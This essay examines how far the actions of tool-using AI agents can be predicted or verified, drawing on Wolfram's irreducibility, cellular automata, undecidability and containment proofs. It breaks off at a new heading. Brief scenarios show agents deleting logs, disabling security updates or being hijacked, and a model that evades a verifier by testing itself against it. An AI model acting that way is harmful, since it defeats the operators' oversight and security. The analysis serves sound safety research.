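# The limits of predicting what an AI system will do when it controls tools, infrastructure or weapons

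## What changes when an AI system can act

An AI system that can run programs, spend money, open valves or aim weapons affects the world directly, whereas one that only answers questions affects it through the people who read its answers. The people responsible for a system that can act will want to know beforehand what it will do. The theory of computation, computer security, control engineering and military policy all bear on how much they can know, and on whether they can keep the system safe without knowing everything. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, is among those who argue that this knowledge has a limit that no engineering will remove.

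In Lex Fridman's May 2023 podcast interview *Stephen Wolfram*, Wolfram described letting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT write code and run it on his own computer, and he imagined it deleting all his files. He then asked how many constraints people would need before they put AIs in charge of weapons, and he doubted that any sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) is perfect. The two cases differ greatly in scale, but the arrangement is similar. A program produces text and something else acts on it, possibly before anyone has read it.

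### Agents, tools and connections

In April 2023, Wolfram's company released a kit for connecting ChatGPT to a user's own computer. *Instant Plugins for ChatGPT* (Wolfram, 2023) includes a toy plugin that adds up the letters of a word, counting a as 1 and b as 2, so that "gnu" scores 7 + 14 + 21 = 42. To answer one question about these scores, ChatGPT ran the plugin on "lion", "zebra" and "gnu", a search through animals that Wolfram had not programmed.

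A language model can use tools because it runs in a loop. It writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. When the text requests a tool, the model stops writing. Ordinary software around the model, which Wolfram calls the "outer loop", sends the request, collects the result and adds it to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and may make another request based on the result.

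This is a simple example of an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, reacting to the results. A tool is anything an agent can call to have an effect outside itself, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a payment account or a valve controller. Other tools in Wolfram's examples took a photograph with his camera, sent him text messages and opened a document on his screen. He left one tool, which would run any code, to readers who "felt brave", and joked about "Skynet risk", a reference to the military AI in the *Terminator* films.

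The model only produces text and cannot touch a disk directly. A command to erase every file does nothing until the outer loop passes it to a shell that has permission to erase them. With a chatbot, a person usually takes that step. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often do harm when users act on their outputs, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model has written, whereas an agent can hack a website by itself. The person may be careless or ill-intentioned, but is at least slow and has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

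Studying the model alone is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous an agent is. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, states that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. It describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it applies the patch and deletes the logs. A more cautious model might have refused, but an agent without write access to the logs could not have deleted them even if its model had accepted the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that agent safety requires safe design of the prompts,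 tools and environment as well as a safe model.

### What agents now operate

Developers have made many of these connections since 2023. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a system had to have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls without help. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. Four of the 30 agents edit files and run terminal commands. Eight of the 13 business agents work through customer-management software, where they can update records.

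Control over these agents is uneven. Some browser agents ask for the user's approval only at risky steps such as payments and logins, while Perplexity's Comet acts on its own once instructed. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, though these may have controls that aren't documented.

Consumer agents have since gained more access to people's accounts. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever services the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI presents them as assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and act before the user asks. In one example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a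 Dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Agents also have higher-stakes uses, though less public detail is available about them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but some evidently already use them for more than that.

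Most of what agents do is still less risky than this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that software work was the most common use, with early signs of adoption in healthcare, finance and cyber-security. Most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as a message to an outside recipient. These findings are reassuring about typical actions, but less so about the rare ones that worry Wolfram.

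### Four things one may want to predict

"Can anyone predict what it will do?" is really several questions. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of freeing space on a file server. The company might want to know:

- the exact next action, meaning which command the agent will issue, character for character;
- the kind of action, for example whether it will compress files, move them or delete them;
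- the rate of failures, meaning in how many runs out of a thousand it will remove a file that somebody needed;
- the worst effect, meaning the most the company could lose in any run at all.

People usually can't predict an agent's exact next action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently even when two prompts appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in its environment. Often this hardly matters, such as when the agent picks between two equivalent commands.

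When an AI system can act, the kind of action it takes matters a good deal, and surprises do more damage. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. Someone could have predicted that the agent would keep the system running and still have missed the security vulnerability it would create.

Testing can show how often a system fails even when no single failure can be predicted. But a low failure rate per action can still make a failure likely over a month. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 10,000, that mistakes are independent, and that it takes 1,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%, on the first day, and about 95% over thirty days. A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. *International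 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the reliability of agents is difficult to evaluate as they gain autonomy and external tools, since each new tool adds situations that the earlier tests did not include.

The worst effect depends much less on the model. If the server keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach, the company will lose at most the work done since the last backup, whatever the agent does. The worst effect can still be hard to work out. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. Nobody could have foreseen this from a list of the minor tool's own permissions.

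### Prediction and bounding

The backup is an example of bounding, which means guaranteeing that effects stay within a stated limit without predicting which action the agent will take. Let A be the set of all sequences of actions that an agent's tools permit, and let h(a) be the harm that a sequence a would cause. Predicting means identifying the a that will occur, while bounding means showing that h(a) ≤ L for every a in A, where L is the most harm one will accept. Bounding does not require knowing how the agent chooses, but it does require an accurate account of A and h, and therefore of the tools and the world they affect.

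A prepaid card with $200 on it limits what an agent can spend through that card, without anyone having to predict the purchases. But if the agent also has an email account, it can still promise a supplier $5,000. A limit therefore applies only to a particular effect through particular channels, and it fails if the agent can produce the same effect through a channel that was overlooked.

Approval steps, like the one before a Dot's refund request, are a partial safeguard. If they work as intended, the request does not start without the user's consent, but the user may have stopped reading the requests before approving them. The agencies also want developers to build in containment that limits the "blast radius" of unexpected behaviour, on the assumption that some will occur.

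Wolfram tends to present the choice more starkly. In an interview with Mangu-Ward, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he said that people can either accept an AI whose actions they cannot wholly predict or restrict it to doing only what they want and can predict, in which case "it can't do very much". An agent that is free to choose its actions but has only a $200 card to spend from fits neither description. How much useful work an agent can do within such limits depends on the task. It can probably do most of the work of buying office supplies, but how much of the work of running a central bank it could do is far less clear.

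### The argument from unpredictability to danger

In his March 2023 essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram writes that AIs may one day seem better than people at running a central bank or waging a war. He asks whether anyone could be sure that they would do nothing "crazy", and he answers no.

1. A capable AI performs computations that have no shortcut. (Wolfram calls such computations irreducible: one cannot find the result with substantially less work than running them.)
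2. So nobody can foresee everything it will do.
3. What nobody can foresee, nobody can guarantee to be safe.
4. So nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI in control of critical systems.

Wolfram argues that neither testing nor proof can guarantee how an AI will behave. An AI may pass every test, but the tests won't show what it will do after, say, a seismic event unlike any before it. He also holds that no one can prove that the AI will never do anything "crazy", under any nontrivial definition of the word. The only systematic way to avoid the problem is to build a system whose computations have shortcuts, but that means giving up the full power of computation.

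The premise that an AI system's computation is irreducible, meaning that nobody can find its result faster than by running it, was less secure for the chatbots of the time. Wolfram himself thought that ChatGPT was in practice doing "quite shallow" computation that would not show irreducibility. But an agent with a shell can write a program of any depth and have the computer run it, so even a shallow model can start an irreducible computation.

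If "everything" means every exact action, then nobody can foresee everything an AI system will do, and the same is true of much simpler software. Drawing a conclusion about safety from this requires the further assumption that one must forecast an agent's actions to guarantee anything about their effects. The prepaid card is a counterexample, because it limits what an agent can spend whatever the agent tries to buy. This is consistent with Wolfram's essay, which accepts that even an irreducible system has particular features one can be sure about. His view is better read as a claim that some narrow guarantees are possible, but never the broad guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad". That claim is harder to answer, because a spending limit is easy to state and enforce, whereas "do not start a war by mistake" is neither, and Wolfram regards even deciding what counts as bad as very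 hard.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns guarantees and doesn't compare AI systems with the people who would otherwise be in control. As Wolfram points out, nobody can prove that the people now in charge of banks and armies won't do something crazy, and leaders have done so many times in the past. Still, he thinks people take some comfort from knowing that human leaders will feel the effects if something goes wrong.

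## Computational irreducibility and what it implies for AI

The claim that some computations have no shortcut grew out of Wolfram's work on cellular automata in the early 1980s. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together at each step according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, which Wolfram calls elementary, the cells lie in a row and are either black or white, and each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight colour combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 elementary rules. Each rule is numbered by reading its eight new colours as a binary number, which for Rule 30 is 00011110.

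These systems contain no randomness or hidden parts. Someone who knows the rule and the starting row therefore has all the information needed to determine the row after a million steps, even if they can't say what it will look like.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes Rule 30 as "left XOR (centre OR right)". In words, a cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

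| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. It adds up a cell's two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd. If it kept the full sums instead, the cell at offset x on step t would hold the number of ways to walk from the starting column to x in t moves of one cell left or right, where x is negative to the left. A walk that ends at x has (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of walks is the binomial coefficient C(t,(t+x)/2), which counts the ways to choose which moves go right. The cell is black exactly when this number is odd. (If t+x is odd, no walk ends at x and the cell is white.) On step 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two outermost cells are black.

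We can even tell whether the coefficient is odd without calculating it. By Lucas' theorem, C(t,k) is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has 1s only in places where t has them too. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses this theorem to analyse Rule 30. For the cell at offset 48,704 on step one million of Rule 90, k is 524,352, or 2^19 + 2^6. One million has 1s in both of those places, so the cell is black. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates. In general, simulating Rule 90 up to row n takes about n² steps, while writing down row n directly takes about n (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*).

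Nobody has found anything like this for Rule 30. Rule 90 only adds, so one can work out the effect of each black cell separately and combine the results, but the "or" in Rule 30 prevents that. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) asked for solutions to three problems he had wondered about for more than 35 years. They concern the centre column, which consists of the cells directly below the starting cell. According to Silicon UK, the prizes are $10,000 each for settling whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether both colours occur equally often in it on average, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells of the column, but all three problems were still open in October 2026, according to the enthusiasts' website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

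Condrey proved that no column of a Rule 30 pattern grown from finitely many black cells ever settles on a single colour. That rules out the simplest kind of repetition, but nobody has proved that a column can't end up alternating between black and white. The edges of the pattern are much better understood. The run of black cells at the right-hand end of each row has length 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved the properties of this nested sequence. Diagonals parallel to that edge repeat for ever. But Nersissian proved that their periods grow without limit further in, and the centre column crosses ever deeper diagonals as it descends. The 54th diagonal from the right edge, for example, repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

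Nobody has found a shortcut to the centre column or proved that none exists. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that running the rule takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth cell. A positive answer to the third prize question would prove only that the task needs at least n steps. That would still allow a method that reaches the millionth cell in a million steps instead of a trillion, which most people would call a shortcut.

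### What counts as irreducible

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is, in effect, to go through the same computation. Zwirn and Delahaye show that this definition is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each row of a cellular automaton and convert only the last one back into the true row. It would never go through the automaton's own states, but it would hardly be a shortcut.

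Their definition allows for such disguises. Let E_n be the nth row of an automaton, and let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach it, producing every earlier row on the way. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes E_n for all n does nearly the same thing, producing in order pieces of data r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on, from which one fixed conversion program can recover the rows E_1, E_2, E_3 and so on. Each conversion must take much less time than T(n)/n, the average time the simulation spends on a step.

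Therefore, no program can compute every E_n substantially faster than the simulation. We can extend any program that computes all the rows so that it converts each r_i into E_i as soon as it appears. The n conversions together add a negligible amount to T(n). The extended program produces every row in order, so it is a step-by-step simulation and cannot be substantially faster than the fastest one. The original program takes almost the same time, so it cannot be substantially faster either.

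This definition concerns a method that works for every n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints the stored answer. It also ignores constant factors, so a computer ten times faster than an irreducible system can still finish first. Irreducible behaviour can therefore still be known. For example, a company can run an agent on a copy of its file server and see which files it deletes. If the agent is given the same files on the real server and makes the same random choices, it will delete the same ones. Irreducibility matters when the company wants to know what the agent would do in all the situations it has not tried, without running each one.

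Zwirn and Delahaye had no proven example of an irreducible system. They list Rules 30 and 110 only as candidates, along with familiar functions such as the nth prime number. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, describe Rule 110 as irreducible without reservation because it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Some questions about its eventual behaviour are therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly for every starting row. The disagreement is mostly over what "irreducibility" means. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as equivalent to undecidability in the long run, whereas Zwirn and Delahaye are concerned with how long it takes to compute the nth row.

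### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Because so few proofs are available, Wolfram bases his expectation that irreducibility is almost everywhere on his own conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. In the chapter of that name in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he proposes that all processes, natural or artificial, can be viewed as computations. The Principle is that almost all of those that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated. If it is true, a brain or a supercomputer used to predict Rule 30 is no more sophisticated than Rule 30 itself, so we can't expect it to find a later state without working through the steps in between.

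The chapter calls this "a bold hypothesis". Wolfram later wrote in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that the Principle "might not be true", and that Rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane or his own brain. In *What Is Ruliology?*, he cites as evidence for the Principle the universality of two very simple systems, Rule 110 and a Turing machine with two states and three colours. (A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time according to a fixed table.) *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical essay, points out that the book states the Principle only in words, but grants that the same is true of the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis about what computers can compute.

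A more serious difficulty is that universality is about what a system can compute, while irreducibility is about how quickly somebody else could get the same result. A laptop is universal, yet anyone can predict what it will do when its program prints the letter A for ever. Wolfram Science, the book's online edition, answers part of this objection by applying the Principle to parts of a system's behaviour as well as to whole systems. On that reading, any patch of Rule 30 that isn't obviously simple involves a computation as sophisticated as any other. This claim is much stronger than the claim that Rule 110 is universal, and the universality proofs don't establish it. The Principle is a reasonable guess about a complicated system that nobody has analysed, but it doesn't prove that a particular AI system has no predictable features.

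### Programs that fail late

In his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram looks at how computational irreducibility affects testing. He examines very small Turing machines that seem to add one to a number. He puts the binary digits of n on the tape, runs the machine until its head moves further right than it started, and reads off the result.

One three-state machine correctly adds one to every input from 0 to 6 but gives 9 for input 7. Adding one to a binary number that ends in 1s means turning those 1s into 0s and carrying a 1 to the left, so 0111 becomes 1000. The machine handles the carry correctly, but if the number ends in 111, its head makes extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits. It therefore fails at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that. Another three-state machine is right up to 14 but gives 20 for 15. A four-state machine is right up to 62 but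 gives 72 for 63, so somebody who tried the inputs in order would see 63 correct answers before the first mistake.

The same thing happens with prohibitions, which look more like the rules people want for AI. Wolfram found a machine that stays within a limited stretch of tape until input 42, when it spreads along the tape forever. Another first enters an endless loop at input 151. A third gives only even numbers until input 32, which produces a 9.

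These examples show that passing any number of tests doesn't guarantee that a program will pass the next one, even if its full description fits on one line. But Wolfram found them by searching through all machines of a given size, and he reports that the ones that fail latest are very rare. By comparison, 8,934 three-state machines and more than 9 million four-state machines add one correctly for every input. The order of the tests also matters. The machine that first fails at 15 also fails on every sixteenth number after that, so a few dozen large numbers picked at random would probably expose it. But Wolfram argues that there is no limit to how rare failures can be in larger programs, so passing random tests makes it more likely that a program is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

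Knowing how these machines work helps to find their failures. The riskiest inputs are numbers such as 7, 15 and 63, whose binary digits are all 1s and which cause the longest carries, so someone who understood carrying would try them first. Among machines with two, three and four states, the latest first failures come at 3, 15 and 63 respectively. Three cases are too few to conclude that the next number is 255, and the essay warns against this kind of inference.

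A proof can cover all inputs at once. Seventeen two-state machines add one correctly, and Wolfram produced formal proofs for each of the three classes of these machines. Such a proof uses induction on m, the number of 1s at the end of the input. It shows that the machine handles m = 0, and that if it handles m, it also handles m + 1. Proofs for correct three-state machines are still manageable, but Wolfram expects proofs for machines with more states to become arbitrarily long.

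This approach works even for Wolfram's most interesting example, a cellular automaton with three colours that should turn any block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. Similar rules first fail when n is 14, 24 or 32. This one produces a messy pattern that takes about 9n steps to settle, with random-looking variations, and a plot of those times gives no assurance that it will always settle. But the messy region has a white boundary, which Wolfram calls a "rind", that can only stay where it is or move inwards, so the pattern can never spread. Inside the rind, the cells follow another elementary rule, Rule 122. The rind could stop moving for good only if the pattern inside died out completely, which cannot happen under Rule 122. This proves, without any forecast of the pattern inside, that the pattern always settles and the automaton always doubles its input.

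This is in tension with another remark in the essay. Wolfram asks why anyone would run a program if they could completely foresee what it will do, and he concludes that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with doing anything computationally significant. That may hold for a proof that covers everything a program does, but people usually want to prove something narrower. For example, a programmer can prove that a program correctly multiplies any pair of thousand-digit numbers without knowing what a particular product will be before running it.

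### From automata to neural networks

Wolfram applies the same ideas on a larger scale to argue that no theorem can exclude "crazy" acts by an AI. Even if people agreed on what counts as bad, they would still have to express it. If they give examples, they can't predict how the AI will extrapolate from them. If they use a precise formal language, they can at least read what they have specified, but they can't work out all of its consequences. He expects that a "constitution" for AIs would also have consequences people couldn't foresee. Human law has ways to patch a rule that turns out badly, but AIs that carry out a constitution automatically would have no way to recognize a bad result as a bug.

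This still leaves room for narrower guarantees, as Wolfram accepts. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features that we can predict by a shortcut, such as the fact that the leftmost cell of Rule 30 is always black. Whether a prohibition falls into such a pocket depends on the system, but nothing in his argument rules out a proof for one as narrow as "never opens both valves at once".

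AI systems may not perform irreducible computations at all. Wolfram concedes that most neural networks don't do so in a single pass, because the input "ripples once through the system" from layer to layer. Unless data is fed back through the network, he writes, the computation is necessarily quite shallow and cannot show irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also suggests that a single pass is not irreducible, since it compares amounts of computation as the number of steps n grows, and one pass through a fixed network has a fixed number of steps.

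Even a shallow computation can be impossible for a person to predict. A single pass through a large model may involve many billions of multiplications, too many for anyone to do in their head. A computer that holds the model can do them quickly, so the easiest way to predict the result is to run the pass. The remaining difficulties, such as not knowing which inputs the model will receive, have other causes.

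When a model takes its own output as input, the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes n passes, one after another. In 2023 Wolfram suspected that this made ChatGPT, or at least an enlarged version of it, formally capable of universal computation, because it could write out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape in an extremely long text. He did not think ChatGPT did this in practice.

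With tools, an agent does not need such a laborious method. It can run Rule 30 in a shell, store intermediate results in files and choose its next action based on the outcome. Tools also expose the agent to its environment, which may be harder to predict than the agent itself. A thermostat follows a simple rule, but nobody can predict the minutes at which it will switch on next January, because that depends on the weather. An agent's actions are similarly hard to predict when they depend on incoming email or market prices. Neither source of unpredictability requires the neural network itself to perform a complex computation.

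In his 2026 essay, Wolfram is less ready to set neural networks apart. He compares them to trained wild animals and suggests that training assembles "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to satisfy its objectives, so some irreducibility might always "spurt out". He is reasoning by analogy with the small machines he studied, and the essay reports no experiment on a trained network that would confirm the idea. It is an empirical question how often an agent's important choices depend on a computation with no known shortcut. An agent that clears space on a file server probably picks files by their names, sizes and dates, and a colleague who knows the server could make a decent guess at which ones it would delete.

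### Predictions at a larger scale

Even where the details are irreducible, a coarser description may be predictable. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether something similar works for cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to replace each block with a single cell, a step called coarse-graining, so that the new cells followed a simple rule of their own. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

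Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded in coarse-graining 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. In their fuller paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that the cause was a lack of computing power rather than something special about these rules, but they could not tell.

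Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. If we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink by one block at each end every three steps. A region of nine black blocks disappears after exactly 15 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Its coarse version has three states, roughly empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and shows where the jams go without tracking individual cars.

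Rule 110 is the most important case because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that it never generates the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. Under Rule 110 a cell turns white (0) only if the three cells above it (the old cell and its neighbours) read 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise it turns black (1). A black cell that follows a white one must therefore have 110 or 001 above it, and if it has 001, the next cell is always black too. So if a new row contains white, black, white, the black cell has 110 above it and the second white cell has 100. If the next cell is black, it must have 001 above it, so the cell after that is also black. This means 0101 is always followed by another 1. If one calls a block of five cells black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, all the blocks are white after the first step and stay white, as cells do under Rule 0.

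This guarantees that something never happens after the first moment, even in a system capable of any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the result may seem trivial, because any irreversible system has some configurations that it can't reach. They give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states that Albert and Culik designed. After suitably filling in the unspecified parts of its rule, they could coarse-grain it into a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The four-state automaton captures three kinds of structure that stay in place permanently while more complicated activity goes on around them.

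They also argue that such descriptions are the norm. In numerical experiments, usually with samples of 10,000 rules, the chance of finding one approached certainty as the blocks became larger. They suggest this is because the rule for a large block contains very little information for its size, since it is only the small original rule applied many times. They could not prove the connection.

A predictable description of an AI system helps someone control it only if it describes something that matters. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that a cellular automaton itself determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and an observer can only choose among those. An agent's owner might be able to prove that the agent never produces a particular sequence of characters and still not know whether it will wipe the customer database.

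### What an agent's owner can still predict

Suppose a company tells an agent to run Rule 30 from one black cell for 100,000 steps, then delete a folder of old reports if the last centre cell is black or compress the folder if it is white. No one knows a way to predict which the agent will do without doing most of the same computation. If Rule 30 is irreducible, there is no shortcut here to predicting either the exact action or the kind of action. But the computation takes about ten billion cell updates, which an ordinary computer can manage, so the company can find out by running the rule before the agent does.

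Now suppose that the agent draws its starting row at random, and only when it begins to run. Simulating it in advance no longer helps, but the rate of deletion is easy to predict. According to a theorem in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026), if each cell in the starting row is independently black or white with equal probability, then every cell on every later step is black with a probability of exactly one half. This is because changing the colour of a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. If the new row is worked out from right to left, each new cell depends on one old cell that hasn't been used yet, which acts as a fresh coin toss. The new row is therefore as random as the old one, and so is every row after it. The theorem doesn't apply to the pattern that grows from a single black cell, for which even the long-run share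 of black cells is an unsolved prize problem.

The worst effect, which is the loss of the folder, hardly depends on Rule 30 at all.

This example is easy because the agent has only two options. If an agent uses a long computation to write a program and then runs it, its options include everything its tools permit, so any bound on its behavior has to come from the limits of those tools or from a proof about the program. Irreducibility rules out a general method that uses little computation to predict such an agent's exact actions in every situation. It also rules out a finite list of facts that covers everything the agent will ever do. It still allows simulating a particular case, estimating a rate under known conditions, or proving that some specific event never happens.

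It also doesn't ensure that people can get the guarantee they most want. But engineers have an advantage over someone studying Rule 30, who has to accept whatever regularities the rule has. They can build an agent's surroundings to make one chosen feature predictable, much as the rind keeps the doubling automaton's pattern from spreading.

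## What no general safety checker can decide

Anyone can find the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column by running the rule for long enough, but running a program may not settle whether it will ever do a particular thing, however long it runs. Suppose a company wants to know whether a program will ever delete its customer database. If the program deletes it on the third day, the company has its answer. If the database is still intact after a year, the company knows only what happened in that year.

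Irreducibility limits how quickly one can get an answer, while undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

A question about programs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The term doesn't apply to a question about just one program. That program either deletes the database at some point or doesn't, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer.

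### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

Suppose an algorithm called Halt can always determine correctly whether a program will stop or run for ever on a given input. We can then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses Halt to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If Halt outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If Halt outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halt outputs about it, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

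The same trick works against a checker of AI systems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagine a verifier that reads any model's code and reports whether the model always behaves acceptably. An adversarial model can contain a copy of the verifier, run that copy on its own code, and misbehave only if it passes.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Behaviour here means the function the program computes, which is the output it gives for each input, or no output if it never stops. If some programs' behaviour has a given property and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property.

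*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) includes the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to a rule such as "never output the password". Given a program q that breaks the rule, and any program T with any input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like q. If T stops, the new program breaks the rule. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it keeps the rule. Anyone who could always tell whether the new program keeps the rule could therefore solve the halting problem.

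The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written. For example, one can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them.

### The proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper makes generous assumptions in favor of the AI's makers, including that they have a precise definition of harm. The AI runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. Its makers want a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. The proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows.

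1. Assume that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it is sealed off. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful routine.
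4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). It reports harm exactly when T stops on I, so it solves the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program a computer can run and can perform at least one harmful act. Neither condition requires much intelligence. An agent with a shell and permission to delete files meets both, if losing the files counts as harm.

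Containment here means a control strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that always gives an answer, never passes a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. It does not rule out a checker whose only errors are refusals of harmless programs. A checker could be safe by refusing everything, but it would be useless. One that refuses any program it cannot prove harmless within an hour is just as safe, if its proofs are sound, and much more useful. It will still refuse some harmless programs, and how much that matters depends on which ones.

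Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", Turing machines that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before stopping. The best one known with five working states wrote 4,098 marks and stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 other machines of that size would never stop, but they still could not prove it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that the record stands. Undecidability means that no single method works for machines of every size, but people were still able to work out which machines of this size stop, after decades of effort.

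### Real computers are finite

Turing's machines have an unlimited tape, unlike real computers. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has 2^M possible states. If it is still running after 2^M steps, it must have been in some state twice. Each state determines the next, so the computer will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for 2^M steps is therefore enough to decide whether it will ever stop or do harm.

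This removes the impossibility but helps little in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that had taken a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 steps. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer requires a much bigger one, whose own properties then need checking. But a simulator with a step counter needs only about twice the memory, so time is the worse obstacle.

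A deadline helps more than finite memory does. If the company will switch its agent off after an hour, it only needs to know what the agent can do in that hour, and simulating the hour will show this for one set of files and random choices. The deadline makes the question decidable. The remaining obstacle is irreducibility, because the company would need a separate simulation for every set of files and every incoming message the agent might encounter.

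### Engineers choose their programs

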